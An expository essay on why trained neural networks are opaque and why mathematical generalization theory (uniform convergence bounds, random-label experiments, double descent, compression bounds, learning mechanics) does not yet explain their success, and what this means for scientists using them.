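# Opacity and the Missing Mathematical Theory of Deep Learning: What They Mean for Using Neural Networks in Science

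## What a trained network is and what scientists use it to claim

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer sets by working through examples. Biologists use such networks to predict the shapes of proteins, astronomers to search telescope data for pulsars, and mathematicians to look for patterns worth proving. Some neuroscientists treat them as models of parts of the brain. No mathematical theory fully explains why trained networks work as well as they do, and nobody can describe everything a large network has learned.

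People disagree about how much this matters for science. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) sharply contrasts scientists, who are mostly optimistic about neural networks, with philosophers, whose writing can give the impression that doing good science with these tools is nearly impossible. Part of the disagreement goes away once one asks exactly what a scientist is using a network to claim.

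### A network small enough to write out

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its task is the "exclusive or": the output should be 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output sits a hidden layer of two units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by constants called weights, adds one more constant (a bias), and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output y is a weighted sum of the two hidden values. One choice of constants that works is:

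h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0), y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 0) the hidden values are 1 and 0, so y = 1. For (1, 1) they are 2 and 1, so y = 0. The network has nine constants, counting those that are zero here. Together their values determine the function the network computes, and changing them usually produces a different one. People often call all the constants "weights", including the biases. Larger networks repeat the same construction, with the outputs of one layer used as inputs to the next. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, put the typical number of weights in the millions and the largest in the trillions.

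A network can have millions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Suppose eight of the nine constants above are already in place, and the last, the weight v on h₂, is −1 instead of −2. Three of the four inputs still give the right output, because h₂ is zero for them. The input (1, 1) gives 2 + v = 1 instead of 0. If the loss is the average squared error over the four cases, then L(v) = (2 + v)²/4, and its slope at v = −1 is 1/2. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, v goes to −1.05 and the loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.226. Further steps move v towards −2.

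Real training does this to every weight at once. If θ is the list of all the weights, each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes and η is the step size. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the trained network is one definite function from inputs to outputs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this procedure is hidden. A researcher can record every weight, every slope and every value of the loss along the way.

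### Why researchers hold data back

The exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so a network that gets those four right has solved the problem. Scientific problems rarely have so few. The usual teaching example is recognizing handwritten digits. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* uses images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a network takes in 784 brightness values. Nobody could list every way of writing a 7, so the user wants generalization, meaning good performance on data that played no part in training.

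A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs, because quite different weights can fit the same examples. The tiny network solves the exclusive or, but so does y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0). Both fit all four examples perfectly but can give different outputs for other inputs.

| Input | Right answer | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
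| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | not in the data | 1 | 0 |

The practical remedy is to split the data. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the routine in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Researchers fit the weights on a training set and then measure performance on a test set of separate examples. If the result is poor, they change settings such as the number of layers or the step size and train again. A test set that is repeatedly used to choose the network gradually stops being a fair test, so careful researchers keep a further portion of the data for those choices and use the test set only at the end.

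The test set estimates the network's expected loss, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], where f is the trained network and the average runs over all pairs (x, y) from the source that supplied the data. This estimate can be precise. A 74-line program in LibreTexts' *Introduction* classifies digits with over 96% accuracy, and on a test set of 10,000 images, the statistical error on a score like that would be about 0.2 percentage points. We can calculate this error without knowing why training succeeded or what the network responds to in an image. But the estimate covers only new data from the same source, and scientists often want to use the network on data from somewhere else.

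### Three things that go by the name "model"

Scientists call networks models, and the word is slippery. The philosopher Florian Boge separates three uses of it.

One use of the network is as a crude model of a brain, in which units stand for neurons and weights for the strength of the connections between them. Buijsman and Durán discuss several mismatches between the two, including the simplicity of artificial neurons, their tidy layers, and a method of computing the slopes that is unrealistic for brain tissue.

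Researchers also use the learning algorithm as an abstract model of human learning, without making claims about neurons. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, for example, argues that image-recognizing networks illustrate how a learner could get from particular views of chairs to the general category *chair*. That comparison can be informative even if the brain does nothing like gradient descent.

The remaining use of "model" is the most common outside neuroscience and psychology. It refers to the input-output mapping at the end of training, which is fitted to data and useful for predicting more data. Astrophysicists found four new pulsars with the help of such a mapping, and it didn't matter whether it resembled an astronomer's brain. A mapping's meaning depends on what people take its inputs and outputs to represent. The little network above can describe the truth of two statements or the state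 of two switches in a circuit, and its nine constants don't determine which. Stein and Raidl avoid the ambiguity of "model" by writing "prediction function" instead.

### Claims about one network and claims that outlive it

A specific-model claim is a claim whose support rests on one trained network. The weaker of its two versions is that the network's outputs are right, and protein structure prediction is the best-known case. When a biologist accepts a structure that the network AlphaFold 2 predicted but no laboratory has measured, the biologist believes it because this network produced it and has a good record. Duede uses protein folding as his example of research in which the outputs are the findings.

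The stronger claim is that the network works the way the phenomenon does. Some neuroscientists claim something like this when they offer a network trained on photographs as an explanation of what the visual cortex does. Accurate outputs are not enough to support this claim. Buijsman and Durán note that changing a few pixels can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, a mistake no human viewer would make. They also cite an observation that AlphaFold 2 can correctly predict the fold of a single hemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain never has that fold without the heme molecule it carries, so the process behind the prediction cannot be the one in the cell.

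A general hypothesis does not mention any one trained network. It may be about the world, in a broad sense that includes mathematics. Duede recounts a case from the study of knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a link between certain geometric properties of knots and an algebraic one, the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This result persuaded them that a relation existed and helped them formulate it. Their hypothesis is about knots, and a proof justifies it.

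Other general hypotheses are about classes of learning systems. Linguists have long argued over whether children need inborn knowledge specific to language to learn one. Standard language models have no such knowledge built into their design, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that their success under realistic learning conditions may count against the strong inborn language faculty that Noam Chomsky proposed. The hypothesis is that learners without language-specific biases can acquire a language, and it covers systems that nobody has built yet and possibly children. Buckner's conclusion that general-purpose mechanisms are enough to learn abstract categories is another hypothesis of this kind.

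A rough way to sort claims is to ask how much support each would lose if someone deleted the file containing the network's weights. The knot theorem would lose none. An unmeasured protein structure would lose all its support, because nobody could probe or retest the network. The language hypothesis is in between. The evidence for it comes from trained networks, but other laboratories can train more of them, and failure to reproduce the result would cast doubt on the hypothesis.

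That in-between case is also why the line here differs slightly from Duede's. He contrasts the context of discovery, where a network only suggests what to investigate, with the context of justification, where its outputs need defending. The knot example belongs to discovery and the protein example to justification. In the language debate, however, the networks are part of the justification for a claim that is not about any one of them.

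### Two gaps in what anyone knows

A theory of deep learning would be mathematics that predicts and explains how networks in general train, what they learn and how well they generalize. Simon and colleagues believe such a theory is on its way, but they write that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks succeed, and that people found the current training methods largely by trial and error. Older learning theory gives guarantees for simpler systems, but large networks do better than those guarantees can explain. In December 2026, the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman argued in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* that mathematics is the way to close this gap.

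The other gap is in understanding a particular trained network. Scientists can inspect all its weights, but nobody can tell from them which patterns in the data it relies on. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes interpreting networks with billions of weights as an unsolved problem. This matters to scientists, the paper explains, because an accurate prediction may rest on a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of the training data. Testing the network on data from the same source may not show which.

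Some work on planetary orbits suggests that these are separate problems, and that a good enough theory might not solve both. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. The law of gravity implied by its outputs was nonsense and changed depending on which portion of the data they looked at.

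Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, followed this up with simplified orbits and varied how many past positions the network could use. They used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values reproduces a given quantity. With only two past positions, the probes recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With a hundred, R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse. The first network represented something close to Newton's description of the motion, while the second represented something close to Kepler's, which gives the shape of the path without the force behind it. The Kepler-like network also predicted better over long stretches, so a physicist choosing by accuracy would have picked the network that represented force less accurately.

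A theory that explained why gradient descent finds accurate predictors of smooth orbits would explain the success of both networks, but the physicist would still have to look inside a given network to find out which description it contained. A more detailed theory might well predict the effect of the number of past positions, so the two gaps are related. But Simon and colleagues themselves expect a theory of training to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. Looking inside also has limits. Liu and colleagues could probe for forces and ellipses because physicists already knew about both, and Vafa and colleagues caution that a probe can find a quantity in a network without showing that the network uses it.

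Conversely, anyone can work out on paper what the nine-constant network computes for any input, but doing so doesn't explain why gradient descent works so well on networks with billions of weights.

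## Why mathematics does not yet explain the success of trained networks

A test set measures how well a trained network generalizes but doesn't explain why. Mathematicians have been looking for an explanation since the late 1960s, when Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began proving theorems about when success on training examples carries over to new ones. But those theorems guarantee almost nothing about networks of the size people now use.

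### One guarantee for every function

Suppose a network sorts images into classes, with a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 for each right answer. A function's training error is then the fraction of the n training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the expected loss from the last section, which here is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. The proof assumes that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from that source.

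Start with a single function h that someone picked before seeing the data. Its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, much like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance of a misleading one:

P(true error of h > training error of h + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

For 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

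Training, however, uses the examples to choose the network, searching through a huge number of functions for one with a low training error. The function it finds may fit those examples only by chance. Similarly, if a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, the odds are better than even that at least one gets ten heads.

So the proof has to allow for luck anywhere in the search. Let H be the set of functions that training could return, and |H| the number of them. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The chance that any function in H has a true error more than ε above its training error is therefore at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Call this δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

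true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Since this holds for every function in H, it holds for whichever one training returns. When |H| = 1, it also applies to a single trained network evaluated on a test set.

A network with one million weights, stored at 32 bits each, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3 and the square root is about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is true but adds no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion training examples.

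The added term drops below 1 only if ln|H| is under about 100,000, which means H contains fewer than about 2^144,000 functions. This would be the case if the trained network belonged to a class whose members each fit in a file of 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The million weights take up 4 megabytes, so the file would have to shrink more than 200-fold for the bound to be informative. To guarantee a true error within 10 percentage points of the training error, it would have to shrink to about 180 bytes. The compression scheme must also be fixed before anyone sees the data, since otherwise one could design a scheme that encodes the finished network in a single bit.

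For infinite classes, theorists replace the count |H| with a measure of capacity, roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the central theorem, that a class has "uniform convergence" exactly when its capacity is finite. Uniform convergence means that, with enough data, the training errors of all functions in the class are close to their true errors at once. A smaller capacity gives a better guarantee, which is why the traditional advice is to keep the class simple, or at least to give up some fit to the training data in exchange for simplicity.

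### Networks that fit random labels

Counting every setting of the weights may be too generous, because gradient descent may only ever reach a small set of functions. The guarantee for that smaller set could then be good. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs (50,000 for training) in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained standard networks on the true labels, then trained them again after replacing the labels with random ones.

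With random labels there is nothing to learn, and one would expect training to stall. It didn't. The researchers changed none of the training settings, and the networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly after only slightly longer training. These are the results with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off:

| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
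|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Any guarantee that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples is the same for random labels as for true ones. Trained on random labels, the Inception network has a training error of 0 and a true error of about 0.9, so a valid guarantee has to allow for a gap at least that large. For the network trained on true labels, the guarantee therefore cannot rule out an error of 90%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give, even though the network's actual error was about 14%.

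The four networks in the table all have between one and two million weights and fit the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracies range from about 51% to about 86%. The largest network is nearly the worst, so the number of weights does not explain these differences.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network also reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction, so a network can memorize the bad labels and still learn the pattern in the good ones.

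The safeguards don't account for the success either. Randomly cropping the training images and penalizing large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. This gain is useful, but the network achieved most of its accuracy without the safeguards. The experiment is now ten years old, and the team reaffirmed its conclusion in a 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

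### A mirror image of the training data

Theorists responded by trying to describe the functions that gradient descent reaches on real data, a smaller set than those it could reach on any data. Many of the resulting bounds use the sizes of the trained weights, or how far the weights have moved from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two such bounds change as the amount of data grows. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while the bounds rose as m^0.68. Quadrupling the data thus cut the error nearly in half and multiplied the bounds by about two and a half. Bounds that get worse with more data while the error falls clearly do not track generalization,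 although these bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that in some cases no better measure would help, because the problem is uniform convergence itself. Their simplest example is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of each input's coordinates. A few of these coordinates carry the signal, and a very large number contain random noise. After training, the weights on the noise coordinates equal the sum of the noise from all the training inputs, with each input's noise multiplied by the sign of its label.

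This does no harm on a new example. Its noise has almost nothing in common with the stored noise, so the signal determines the answer, moving the output by 4 in the right direction. For a training example, the noise matches part of what the weights have stored, which adds roughly another 32 in the right direction. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the rest unchanged, the noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets every one of these mirrored examples wrong.

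The noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence requires a typical dataset to be representative for every function that training might return, including the function trained on its mirror image. For that function, the dataset is as unrepresentative as possible. The added term in the bound must therefore be close to 1, even if we consider only the functions gradient descent returns and all of them have a tiny true error.

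The same thing happened with a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. Test error fell steadily with more data, but when the researchers moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong. They conjecture that deep networks in general have a simple overall shape that generalizes well, but also tiny irregularities around the training points that make the bound useless.

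That last step is a conjecture, and the proofs cover constructed examples without an explicit penalty on the weights. The problem may also be avoidable. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post from about 2022, mentions two papers that avoid it by introducing a second, auxiliary class of functions. Its author remained pessimistic, partly because of a large comparison in which networks that scored as more complex on many proposed measures often had the smaller gap between training and test error, the reverse of what was expected.

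### Why more weights can help

In the traditional picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. A model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits the noise, so error is lowest in between. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to larger models. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, test error first falls and then rises, as the old theory would suggest, and peaks near the point where the model is just big enough to fit the training data perfectly. With still more weights it falls again, sometimes below the earlier minimum. This pattern, called double descent, occurs in neural networks and in some much simpler methods.

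Part of the reason is that a bigger model has more ways to fit the same data, and gradient descent does not end up at a random one. Suppose a model has two weights, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 0) and (1,000, −999). The slope of the loss is always the same for both weights, so if both start at zero, they rise together and stop at (½, ½). Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares. The loss has no term that favors small weights, so this preference is a side effect of gradient descent. Theorists call such a side effect an implicit bias.

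At the peak of the curve there may be only one function that fits the data, and it has to twist sharply to pass through every point. A larger class contains smoother functions that also pass through every point. If training favours the smoother ones, extra weights can reduce the error.

We still need to know why the smoother function should predict new data correctly, and Sterkenburg and colleagues think current explanations don't answer this. Older theorems connected the simplicity of a class of functions to generalization without assuming anything about whether the world is simple. In the newer accounts, training favors simple individual functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that similarly connects the simplicity of a single function to generalization. Calling this preference Occam's razor therefore makes it sound better justified than it is. It also isn't clear what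 "simple" means for one function, because a function that is short to write in one language may be long in another.

Whether the simplicity bias helps seems to depend on the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who traced the bias to the max(·, 0) operation in the hidden units. Networks that use this operation are close to optimal for classifying images, but other choices do better on some tasks, such as learning from tables of measurements, which are common in science.

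### Counting bits instead of weights

A small change to the union bound makes it much more useful for large networks. The original proof divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among all the functions in H. Nothing requires equal shares. Before seeing the data, give each function a weight P(h), called a prior, so that the weights add up to at most 1, and let function h use the share δP(h). The same steps now lead to

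true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that giving every function the same weight, 1/|H|, recovers the earlier bound. Suppose we instead give more weight to functions with short descriptions, so that one whose file takes b bits gets a weight of about 2^(−b). The bound then depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, not on the size of the class. PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, apply the same idea to a distribution over similar networks, and can be tighter because no single network has to be specified exactly.

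*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to train a network, then put its training error and compressed file size into the formula. If our million-weight network fitted its 50,000 examples perfectly and compressed to 5 kilobytes, its true error would be at most about 53%. This bound is loose for a network that may be wrong 14% of the time, but it is low enough to rule out guessing.

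Informative bounds are possible even for very large models, because they train on so much data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, gave the first such bounds for pretrained language models, with close to a billion weights. Larger models compressed better and had better bounds, the opposite of what counting weights would suggest. But these bounds treated each document as one example. Because there are far fewer documents than words, the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote poor text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). That paper instead counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads one at a time, and reports informative bounds for LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

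A rough calculation shows why the number of tokens matters so much. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each come to 1.12 trillion bits. If each of the 1.2 trillion tokens were an independent example, the added term would be about 0.57 before any compression. Tokens in a text are not independent, and language models use a different kind of loss, so real bounds take more work to derive. Still, the model has only about one bit per token, while our image classifier had 640 bits per example.

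Wilson concludes that generalization in deep learning is not paradoxical. He reproduces the behaviour that seems strange in neural networks with models that nobody finds mysterious. One is a polynomial containing powers of x up to x^150, with a penalty that grows with the power. If the penalty doubles at each step, a coefficient on x^10 is penalized 1,024 times as much as a constant term of the same size. When the data lie along a line, the fitted polynomial is close to a line, because that fit has the smallest penalty. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit the noise. Wilson also reproduces the CIFAR10 experiment with a Gaussian process (an older statistical method) and double descent with a linear model. He argues that a model should be able to represent almost anything but have a bias toward simple answers.

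This removes the paradox, because a method that can fit noise can still do well on data that has a pattern. But it doesn't answer the question about the pattern. The compression bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible, and Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this is a fact about the data, which the bound cannot establish. The recipe also needs the finished file, so it can certify success after training but cannot predict it. And a bound on a compressed network may not hold for the original. In the example with the mirrored noise, deleting the noise weights would give an excellent bound for the remaining network, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the classifier that was trained. Wilson doesn't claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists how networks form their internal representations among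 the things that remain distinctive about it.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think theorists should spend less effort on worst-case guarantees and more on accurately predicting what usually happens, as physicists do when they calculate the pressure of a gas from the typical behaviour of its molecules. They call this kind of theory learning mechanics and cite five kinds of evidence that it is emerging: simplified networks that can be solved exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings such as the step size, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

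Deep linear networks are a good example of the exactly solvable kind. They have several layers but no max(·, 0) operation between them. The smallest one has two weights in a row, y = abx. Suppose the right answer is always sx, where s is the strength of the pattern, and the inputs have an average square of 1. Take the loss to be half the average squared error, ½(s − ab)². If the weights start out equal and the steps are very small, the product u = ab changes at the rate

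du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for population growth with limited food. The network learns almost nothing at first, then learns quickly, then levels off at u = s. Starting from u = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. With a single weight, y = wx, both would be half learned at the same time, so two layers are enough to make the network learn strong patterns first. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, given suitable starting weights and standardized inputs, the training of larger linear networks separates into equations of this kind, one for each pattern in the data. If the real patterns are strong and the noise is weak, a network could learn most of the real patterns before it learns the noise, which may be one reason that networks generalize.

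Using only linear layers makes the equations solvable, but it also limits the network's output to a multiple of the input, or a weighted sum when there are several inputs. No number of linear layers can compute the exclusive or, which the nine-constant network from the last section computed with one hidden layer.

Another simplification is to imagine hidden layers with infinitely many units. With the usual way of scaling the starting weights, something odd happens in this limit: each weight barely moves, but there are so many of them that the output changes a great deal. The network then stays close to a straight-line approximation around its starting point,

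f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and the slopes are taken with respect to the weights. Training becomes ordinary linear regression on fixed quantities, which theorists can solve. They can even predict the average test error for a given task, and the predictions match experiments on such networks. But the hidden units go on responding to the data just as they did at random initialization. Real networks learn new internal features, and for that reason they often need fewer examples than this "lazy" limit implies.

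If we shrink the network's output more strongly as the layers get wider, we reach a different limit, in which the weights have to move further and the hidden units do adapt. The mathematics is harder, but it has led to a method that engineers use. The best step size ordinarily changes with the width of the network, and the theory shows how to rescale the settings so that it stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a small network, with less computation, and use the result on a large one. Simon and colleagues describe a widespread suspicion that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, but nobody has yet made this precise or proved it.

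The best-known empirical regularities are the scaling laws. Within a family of networks, test loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation. If the exponent for data were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the loss by about a fifth. Companies use these laws to plan expensive training runs. The exponents come from fitting curves to earlier runs, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably predict them from the data and the network's design.

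Other cases are better understood. Suppose the loss near its minimum is approximately ½λw², where w is a weight and λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with step size η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. In typical networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theorists can explain quantitatively how the growing oscillations stop this rise by pushing the weights towards flatter regions. They are less sure why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks, or how this relates to generalization.

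The behaviour that recurs across different networks may be the most relevant to scientists. Image-generating networks with quite different designs can produce almost identical pictures from the same random input. Networks trained separately also tend to develop similar internal representations, although the degree of similarity depends on the measure used. If results like these hold up, an explanation of one network could apply to many others.

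### How far the sceptics have moved

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* softens a sceptical review of Simon and colleagues that the same writer had just published. After reading more of the work on infinite width, he grants that it is a real tradition with predictions that have come true in practice, and he now recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers. His main doubt remains, because he sees nothing in that work that answers the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues and by Nagarajan and Kolter. He doesn't think anyone is close to a theory of why gradient descent generalizes, why some designs work better than others and which features a network will learn.

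He also regards those two results as damning for PAC-Bayes bounds, which Wilson considers the right framework. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. A compression bound shows how a model with billions of weights can generalize well at all, but it doesn't predict how well a particular design will do on a particular kind of data.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that deep learning has real regularities, such as improvement with more computation, but says they usually hold only in settings much like those where people found them. He finds little in deep learning with the range of gravity, which both pulls objects to the ground and keeps the Moon in orbit. Simon and colleagues would reply that deep learning is young as an experimental science, and that other sciences took decades to reach their main theories. They also agree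 that a theory of training will need a theory of data too. No learning method does well on every conceivable dataset, so an explanation of why networks succeed has to include some feature of the data on which they do.

The question was still open in late 2026. Sterkenburg and colleagues called the debate far from settled in August, and Tsimerman's appeal to mathematicians followed in December.

### What a finished theory would tell a scientist

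If the optimists succeed, a biologist with 5,000 labelled cells could measure some statistics of the data and, before training anything, estimate the error to expect from each type of network and how much another 5,000 cells would help. She could find out whether the networks' bias toward simple functions suits her kind of data. She would also know which patterns a network is likely to learn first, and so which weak but real effects it might miss. At present she has to learn most of this by trial and error.

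A theory of training would help her less in deciding whether to trust a finished network's outputs, since a test set already estimates its error on new cells from the same source. If the next batch comes from a different laboratory with a different microscope, she could use the theory to predict how the network would respond to a change she can describe, but not to find out what had changed.

She would also still have to look inside her own network to find out what it had learned, as with the networks trained on planetary orbits. Learning mechanics mainly describes averages and other coarse quantities. The irregularities that Nagarajan and Kolter found depend on the specific training set, so two networks could have the same expected error and still give different outputs for the same cell. Some philosophers, including Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, nevertheless think that understanding a trained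 network requires understanding why it generalizes.

A mathematical theory of deep learning would matter most for general hypotheses about learning systems. In the debate over inborn knowledge of language, for instance, a critic can always say that a new network design, or training examples more like those a child encounters, would give a different result. A theory that linked a learner's design and the statistics of its data to what it learns would cover networks that nobody has trained. It would apply to children only if they learn in a sufficiently similar way, which psychologists would have to find out.

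## Why a network stays opaque when every weight is known

The nine-constant network that solves the exclusive or is easy to understand. Its first hidden value is the number of inputs that are 1, its second is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is the first value minus twice the second. A network with the other set of weights that solves the problem subtracts one input from the other and ignores the sign. The two networks give the same outputs for all four input pairs, but anyone who reads the weights can see which method each one uses.

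GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network from Google DeepMind, has 36.7 million weights. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to calculate the state six hours from now. Scientists can print out every weight and follow a forecast through every multiplication, but nobody can state the rule that GraphCast follows, so people call such a network opaque.

### Opaque to whom, and when

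Philosophers usually start from a definition in Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature the person is.

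On this definition, opacity depends on the person. GraphCast may be more opaque to a meteorologist than to the engineers who trained it, although the limits of human memory and patience apply to both. Opacity can also change over time. Scientists run some simulations because nobody can solve the equations on paper, and Humphreys thinks the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a solution.

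We also have to say whether we mean the process that produced GraphCast's weights or the one that turns today's weather into a forecast. Finally, the unknown element has to be relevant. Humphreys points out that one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to write down. Similarly, if most of GraphCast's multiplications don't matter for deciding whether to trust a forecast, not knowing them doesn't make the forecast opaque.

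Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers treat opacity as a property of the AI system and others as a feature of people's situation. Humphreys treats it as a relation between the two. San Pedro adds in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees.

Humphreys, writing about simulations, emphasized that they are too fast and complex for anyone to follow. At one multiplication a second, using each of GraphCast's weights just once would take about 14 months without a break. But Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the real obstacle. Even simple calculations run too fast to watch, and we can still read the record afterwards. Someone with enough lifetimes to check GraphCast's arithmetic might still not see how the steps work together. With the nine-constant network, we checked the arithmetic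 and also noticed that it amounted to counting.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three things a user might know about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the data and hardware used. She argues that a user can have any one of these without the others.

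For GraphCast, run transparency would include knowing which weather data went in and whether the computer worked properly. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer. Reading the program would not reveal such errors. Training is also a run, and its data can leave traces in the network. When Google researchers generated images that their image-recognition network strongly associated with "dumbbell", the images showed dumbbells with arms attached. The researchers suspected that no training image had shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

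Structural transparency is easier to achieve for GraphCast than for many large scientific programs, because its code mostly repeats a few simple operations across 16 processing layers. In older software, the structure can hide mistakes. Cosmologists who calculated the same quantity with two standard packages found coding errors their field had missed.

We mainly lack functional transparency for GraphCast, and we lack only half of it. Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms. People wrote the learning algorithm, gradient descent, and know what it does. The other is the procedure the trained network follows to get from today's weather to a forecast. We have that procedure as a list of 36.7 million numbers, but not in a form that would let a meteorologist explain why it works or predict when it will fail.

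### Not knowing how, and not knowing what

Florian Boge divides this ignorance differently. How-opacity is not knowing how a network changes its function in response to data. What-opacity is not knowing what the network has learned, meaning which features of the data account for its success.

In one of his examples, from particle physics, Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out simulated collisions that produced a new particle. Physicists normally help by calculating useful quantities from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Without these quantities, other methods did much worse, but deep networks did nearly as well as with them. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the networks were working out the same information themselves. They could conclude this because they already knew which quantities were useful. If a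 network found an unexpected kind of particle, physicists might not know which quantities to look for.

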